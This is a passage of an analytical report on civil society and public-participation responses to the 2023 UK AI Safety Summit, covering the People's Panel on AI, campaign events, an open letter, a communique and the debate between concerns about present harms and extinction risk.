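Tennison and Davies write that the members felt mostly fear at first and grew more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. Once they had seen that ChatGPT lacked information about recent events, it seemed less magical and more like a tool. After talking to scientists, some members concluded that medical AI would mainly save time and could not outdo a doctor where data was missing.

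The evidence for this change is testimony from the people involved. A facilitator reported that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, but did not say how many. One member described moving from the middle towards hope, while another was "still on the fence" on the Wednesday. Members' initial views are also less clear than the organisers suggest. When they asked members on the first Zoom call for one word about AI, the answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential".

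Some members probably felt more hopeful by the end of the week, but the reason is uncertain. Four intense days with new friends and attentive experts could have raised their spirits, and Janet Wiegold, a member, recalled that several of them called the experience life-changing. Any hope based on chatbots lacking information about recent events may not last, since many can now search the web for it.

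### How much authority the panel had

The panel's eleven members were too few to measure national opinion, since one person changing their mind would have moved any percentage by about nine points. A larger panel can include more kinds of experience. *Beyond Digital ID* (Purser, 2026) describes a separate People's Panel on Digital ID with around 120 members, also chosen by lottery. But a larger panel alone does not make up for the missing views of people who never volunteer.

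Connected by Data acknowledged in the AI Fringe paper that "No one group can speak for the entire public" and that the members did not agree on everything. The list of recommendations does not include votes, so readers cannot tell where the members disagreed.

The organisers argue that a panel offers informed judgement. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that surveys can capture many people's attitudes, but deliberation is better for complicated questions with trade-offs. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reported a related argument that Helena Hollis, then a researcher at Connected by Data, made at a conference in March 2024. She said that anyone can answer a question about what sort of life they want, but only certain people can answer one about what AI can do.

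This is a good argument for asking the public about values, such as whether a machine should ever replace a juror, but a weaker one for asking about technical questions, such as what a flight recorder should store. The results show that 11 volunteers with expert help could reach considered views. They don't "prove", as Connected by Data wrote, that the public can understand AI quickly and at relatively little cost. The organisers described the cost only as a small share of a whole event's cost.

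Connected by Data, which convened the panel, also had a conflict of interest, because it campaigns for public participation and the panel recommended more of it. Members wanted citizens on a global body, citizens at the centre of British policy and the panel itself to continue. Some of these recommendations responded to a question from Connected by Data, which had asked members to imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI. The organisers had also taken members to a session on public voice, where Stilgoe praised the panel. None of the four experts on Thursday came from an AI company.

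Separate facilitators and an outside evaluator gave some protection against undue influence. Members also seem to have been able to pursue their own concerns, since the training fund and the flight recorder had little to do with participation. Still, the call for more participation would have been more convincing if the convener had not already been campaigning for it.

### Reception and the panel's later work

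People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said the presentation was the most important event of the week for him and that the debate had not included enough from the public. Another audience member particularly liked the proposal on work because it was "specific and tangible". The remarks that Davies published contain no promise to act on any recommendation.

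The panel soon reached other audiences. Wiegold and Sharif Hassan spoke in its half-hour session near the start of techUK's Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December (techUK, 2023). In January Wiegold addressed a conference on AI in education at a school in Truro. Margaret Colling spoke in March at AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference. More than four months after the panel had asked for a lasting role for citizens, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said at the same conference that she knew of no consultation process that gave citizens a meaningful say on matters like AI, according to Computer Weekly.

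Connected by Data had not planned to keep the group together, but the members wanted to continue and met monthly on Zoom. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* promised support until the end of March 2024. In a policy brief, the organisation asked for future summits to include a similar review by the public, for sponsors to pay for it, and for decision-makers to use the results.

Public Voices in AI, a research programme, then commissioned Connected by Data to run a new advisory panel of six people who had already taken part in public discussions about AI. Its members included people named Margaret, Sharif and Adam, first names that also appear on the 2023 list. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* records that in November 2024 the panel commented on government officials' early ideas for a "digital centre of government". A researcher on the programme wrote that the panel's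 input had greatly helped the programme's review of evidence, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*.

### Later summits and the effect on policy

At the later summits, Connected by Data concentrated on bringing specialists together. It helped organise the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the India summit. Its *Annual Report 2025–26* records more than 90 studies and projects at the second symposium and over 250 participants, including those at an official pre-summit event. The second symposium was larger than the 2023 panel, but it was mainly for researchers and practitioners.

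The public had little presence at the India summit itself. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies described how recordings of pupils from a Luton school played for a few minutes at the British pavilion. He guessed that such testimony made up less than 1% of what delegates might have come across. He proposed a citizens' hub at future conferences, where members of the public could talk to delegates directly.

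Connected by Data has continued to use the 2023 panel as a model. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) offered a "deliberative review" of summits as one of five ways to involve the public in AI governance. In March 2026 Davies presented the panel to practitioners as a proof of concept for quick deliberation. Let's Talk AI, a national campaign on AI literacy, began the next month with Colling as one of its public faces. Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield saw "a clear line of impact" from the panel to the campaign, though she has worked closely with Connected by Data.

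The organisation's clearest influence on policy came from a different project in autumn 2025, in which more than 1,000 students discussed generative AI in education. An official at the Department for Education confirmed that their views had informed its new safety standards for AI products in schools. The section on the panel's effects in the Connected by Data report mentions the advisory panel and the literacy campaign, but no law or government policy. A standing citizens' assembly on AI, which would resemble the lasting role the panel wanted, was still only a recommendation in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

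Other organisations will soon have to take up the method if it is to continue, because Connected by Data is winding up in 2027. Tennison always meant it to last for three to five years. In *Why we're winding up in 2027* (2026), she explained that she expected the problems to have changed by then and wanted time to hand over the work properly. She planned to spend six months exploring whether the company could survive in another form, perhaps as a home for the symposium. She hoped that closing would encourage others to step forward, but admitted that she was struggling to find people to help run its network of civil society groups.

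## Events held by campaign groups, from present harms to extinction risk

Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel, also helped lead the protest against the summit. In the two days before delegates met, campaign groups held three events. Speakers at two of them thought the government was worrying about distant risks while AI was already doing harm. The organisers of the third, in a hall next to Bletchley Park, feared that AI could wipe out humanity and wanted the summit to address that risk.

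### The AI and Society Forum

Promising Trouble, an organisation that promotes community power over technology, held the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October. Its leader, Coldicutt (2023), had explained the thinking behind it a few weeks earlier in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*. She argued that AI safety is mainly a question of power and influence, though technologists tend to treat it as a technical puzzle. She also argued that whoever sets the rules for AI gains a great deal of power, which becomes global if governments agree on global rules. The press release announcing the summit, she noted, had quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society.

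This is why the guest list mattered so much to campaigners. But even a fairly chosen body would need to answer technical questions, such as whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

Civil society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more open. By early October Coldicutt had concluded that they would fail, so her team offered 154 free tickets to an event for campaigners, activists and "experts by experience" without big institutions behind them. The invitation, *AI and Society Forum*, reserved tickets for five groups: "changemakers", think tanks and policymakers, academics, funders and other social-purpose institutions, and business. The Forum ran alongside the Fringe and aimed to make room for people under-represented at the summit and at other events around the Fringe.

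About 150 people came, and 40 contributors led 18 sessions, according to *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023). The sessions covered racial bias, automation in schools, labour organising, and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Abeba Birhane, who also met the People's Panel that day, gave a keynote. Coldicutt wrote that it shared themes with a paper Birhane had co-written on how hateful content grows as developers build larger datasets for generative AI. Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, joined a side conversation in the afternoon.

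Connected by Data ran a 45-minute workshop to draw up an alternative agenda for the Bletchley summit. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, described how the organisers started with 12 challenges from a House of Commons committee, ranging from bias to existential risk, and added a few of their own. Participants thought the list focused too much on things and not enough on people. They suggested more subjects, such as hidden labour and regulatory capture, where companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, and then voted. None of the five winning themes came from the committee's list, so existential risk was not among them.

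| Theme | What the group wanted from a summit | Some of its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| People power | Innovation in people over technology | Citizens' juries; cooperatives; access to leaders |
| Equity | A level playing field | Open foundation models; computing power as a basic utility |
| Democracy | A treaty on regulatory standards | A civilian "NATO for AI" with diverse perspectives |
| Regulatory capture | British leadership in putting people and planet before profit | An official human rights framework for AI |
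| Economic growth | Growth that benefits everyone | A stimulus for growth; more free time; attention to displaced workers |

These ambitions are broad, as one would expect after 45 minutes, and the participants disagreed about whether to accept AI at all. When the organisers asked for messages to the real summit in about five words, one person wrote "Quality standards for AI" and another wrote "Resist AI".

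### The People's AI Summit

The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation that works on democracy, data rights and disinformation, led a coalition that held the People's AI Summit on 30 October, the day the Fringe opened. The event, also called the People's Summit for AI Safety, was separate from the Fringe. It was a public livestream with questions from journalists.

The technology researcher Stephanie Hare moderated The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit*. The other advertised speakers came from research, law and film. They included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, the computer scientist Deb Raji, Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, and Cori Crider of the legal group Foxglove. They also included Alex Winter, an actor and director who had played a leading part in that year's Hollywood strikes, and Gale Anne Hurd, who had produced *The Terminator*.

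The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* listed four demands:

1. real competition in AI, to break up monopolies;
2. regulation that puts privacy and safety first;
3. aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination;
4. urgent measures by the large platforms against AI-generated election disinformation.

Crider argued for tackling monopoly first. People who cut themselves on a bad can-opener buy another brand, she said, but people who see pictures of self-harm on Instagram have few other places to go. She thought the lack of competition also made the platforms rich enough to ignore fines. She wanted Rishi Sunak to protect the Digital Markets Bill, then before Parliament, from lobbyists. Her argument explains why companies can neglect safety, but the demand for regulation would still matter if there were more competition, because rival platforms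 might compete for attention with even more harmful posts.

Carsten Jung, an economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, wrote a paper that called for an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub, a technical agency with access to the most important AI infrastructure. The coalition rejected a leaked plan for a "global network" to coordinate policy. Zamaan Qureshi of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group, preferred to build on European law and American competition proposals.

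The Citizens also investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team driving the summit's agenda, and alleged conflicts of interest with large technology companies. It objected as well that several members supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into existential risk. A financial stake in an AI company gives an adviser a reason to be lenient with it. Believing that AI could be catastrophic hardly does, though it may affect which risks the adviser puts first.

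On 2 November the group bought online adverts aimed at delegates in and around Bletchley Park. The AI-generated adverts accused Sunak of letting Twitter, Meta and other platforms set the agenda. Clara Maguire, executive director of The Citizens, said in its announcement, *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads*, that she wanted delegates to know that they too were targets of "digitally altered imagery". The campaign neatly demonstrated a present harm, but the announcement, published the day the adverts started, gave no figure for how many delegates saw them.

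Maguire was just as hostile to Nick Clegg representing Meta at Bletchley. In The Citizens' *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*, she compared his presence to a fox guarding a hen house. Clegg had spoken at the Fringe the day before.

### The talks at Wilton Hall

On the afternoon of 31 October, the Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture held talks at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park. The Observatory tries to draw public attention to existential risk. Conjecture is a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the two groups said they wanted to discuss what the summit "should produce". The event, which was not part of the Fringe, offered 260 free places and a livestream.

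It was their second event. The first was at Conway Hall in London on 10 October, and its advertised line-up included the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the MP Robert Buckland, according to London Futurists, a discussion group that supported it. In an invitation to the second event, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Otto wrote that more than 250 people had attended the first. He also complained that society "will not have a say" in the summit because so few people could go, a complaint much like Coldicutt's.

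Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the main speaker at Wilton Hall. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, spoke after him. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* also listed a panel with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, the investor Jaan Tallinn, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, a journalist from *The Economist* and a senior Dutch official. Some of those present were going on to the summit. London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* described Leahy as one of the hundred or so people who would attend.

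Several speakers had put their demands in writing that autumn, which shows what they wanted from governments, though not necessarily what they said in the hall. The most ambitious came from Conjecture. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed three policies against extinction risk:

- **An international consortium.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described it as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits.
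- **A global compute cap.** No developer could use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train an AI system.
- **Affirmative safety evaluations.** Developers would have to show that their systems were safe enough, instead of waiting for somebody else to prove them dangerous.

The cap would probably be the easiest to check, because the largest training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to build better models with the same amount. The consortium raises Coldicutt's concern about power in its most extreme form, since one body would control the world's most capable AI. Its supporters would answer that a single accountable monopoly is safer than a race between companies. That depends on the body staying accountable and on countries outside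 it accepting the ban.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, made more modest demands. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) proposed a Declaration on AI Safety and a roadmap for the work after it. A two-day meeting could realistically agree on a declaration, whereas a worldwide moratorium was far beyond its reach. The recommendations (Brakel, 2023) opened with a quotation from Russell, who pointed out that Chernobyl had destroyed lives and also decimated the nuclear industry. On this view, precautions protect the field as well as the public.

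### The open letter

The best-known protest was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, coordinated by Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. All three were due to speak at the AI and Society Forum the next day, according to Cantwell-Corn in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

More than 100 organisations and individuals signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* listed Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and British unions such as Unite, Unison and Prospect among them. The signatories also included Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Mozilla and the Open Data Institute were partners of the Fringe, and the AI Now Institute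 had a place at the summit itself.

The signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members, and the main American and European federations. Their memberships overlap, because national bodies such as the TUC belong to the international ones, and a leader's signature does not show what each member thought. Even so, memberships of this size made it odd to discuss AI's effect on society without a union present.

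In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, while companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. They also called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks and gave examples of harm "in the here and now", such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender judging an applicant by postcode. Other concerns they mentioned were biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses.

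They argued that dealing with these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They asked for an equal seat at the table, both at the summit and in the work after it. The letter proposed no particular law. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias, a problem ministers could have tackled without an international agreement.

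The *Financial Times* reported the story first. The coordinators' list of coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including the BBC's evening television news, Sky News and *Scientific American*. This somewhat overstates the letter's reach, because news agency stories printed by several outlets appear more than once. The letter's website had about 4,600 unique visitors, so the text itself evidently got less attention from the wider public than from journalists.

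### The communique from inside the summit

Some of the civil society guests at Bletchley published a joint statement on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Seven organisations and five individuals signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (CDT, 2023). They include the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group; the Ada Lovelace Institute; the Algorithmic Justice League; and Marietje Schaake, who chaired one of the roundtables that day.

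The signatories agreed with the open letter about present harms and about who was missing. They admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for all the communities that AI affects, particularly outside the Global North. But they were much more specific about what governments should do. They wanted officials to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones that would:

- require independent testing at every stage of development and use;
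- settle who is liable when something goes wrong and how people can get redress;
- give regulators the power to impose sanctions.

They also set conditions for any institute that came out of the summit. It should examine AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and ask whether AI is the right tool for the task. Its research should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms of its access to data. They added that the need for more research in some areas should not delay measures the evidence already justified, such as compulsory transparency.

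Kak and Raji were both on the programme for the People's AI Summit and then went to Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Crider had made a similar argument to a livestream audience three days earlier. Summit attendees therefore heard the campaigners' case, although from few people.

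One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that works on extreme risks, so groups that doubted those risks were not the only ones to support regulating present harms.

### Whether remote risks displaced present harms

Campaigners feared that attention to extinction would leave less for other problems. In Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija said the summit should not "be led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'". In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said an agreement to do more research looked like a step in the wrong direction, because researchers had already spent a decade on AI ethics and regulation and developed many solutions.

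According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Russell argued for early action because people have for the first time deliberately set out to create something cleverer than themselves, and look likely to succeed. If that goes badly, there may be no second chance, so waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting too late. The action also has to be international, since a system that escapes control in one country could threaten the others. This is a strong reason to prepare even if the probability is low, but it leaves open how much governments should spend and which precautions would work.

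Ciaran Martin, who wrote the essay and once headed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and thought it worthwhile. He was sceptical of extinction warnings but accepted that somebody should monitor the risk. He thought the difficult question was how to divide limited effort. He recalled that governments once feared a "Cyber 9/11" and paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which then allowed theft and disruption on an industrial scale.

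That example shows how displacement can happen, and it is better evidence than most of what either side offered. But one mistaken forecast about cyber attacks is weak evidence about the danger of a different technology. The campaigners' statements also don't show that officials would have regulated hiring software or facial recognition without the summit. Martin thought the realistic alternative to Bletchley was nothing, "not a better summit". Martin also cited an objection from Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute that supplies of energy and water limit how far the technology can go. Such limits might slow development, but they don't show that it would stop before producing dangerous systems.

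The two sides also disagreed about how far the same measures could deal with both kinds of risk. The letter and the communique treated action on present harms as preparation for later ones. This argument is convincing for liability, inspection powers and independent testing, which regulators would need in either case. It is weaker for loss of control, because a regulator good at finding bias in loan decisions would still need other methods to test whether a model can evade its developers' safeguards. Martin argued that the challenges are largely separate, so there is "no single such thing as AI safety".

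Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave a speech in London that week. Connected by Data noted *Politico*'s comment that her remarks echoed civil society's concerns. Martin thought she had handled the tension better than Sunak, by stressing practical risks without entirely dismissing existential ones.

### The government's answer

Sunak had answered this kind of criticism on 26 October, four days before the letter. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the summit should concentrate on extreme risks because the consequences would be so serious. He refused to rush into regulation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. It would first build up its own ability to test models, and had already invested £100 million in the taskforce for this purpose. In *UK Prime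 Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he also promised that the new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms.

His point about understanding is reasonable for frontier models, whose abilities surprise even their developers, but much less so for the software discussed in the open letter. Researchers had studied biased decisions and biometric surveillance for years, and the communique's signatories thought there was already enough evidence to legislate. The government still left those subjects to other forums.

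### Distrust of voluntary commitments

Campaigners focused on present harms and those focused on extinction risk agreed that companies should not police themselves. Maguire objected to a summit where technology firms reported to world leaders on "progress against voluntary commitments". Miotti, whose concern was extinction, called such commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response. The communique's signatories wanted enforceable rules, and cited medicines, cars and aircraft as industries where safety regulation had helped innovation. Even Sunak acknowledged that only the organisations developing new AI were testing its safety, though he concluded that government should do its own testing before it wrote laws.

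Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the international consensus on the dangers of frontier AI. But he also said that this focus must not detract from the concrete harms of existing systems, as The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reported.

Most of these groups might have united behind compulsory independent testing, some of which Jung's monitoring hub could have carried out, but they would still have had to agree on what to test. Miotti wanted to stop developers from building the most powerful systems until they could show the systems were safe, whereas the communique's signatories wanted tests of any system that affected people's lives, including software that decides who gets a benefit payment.
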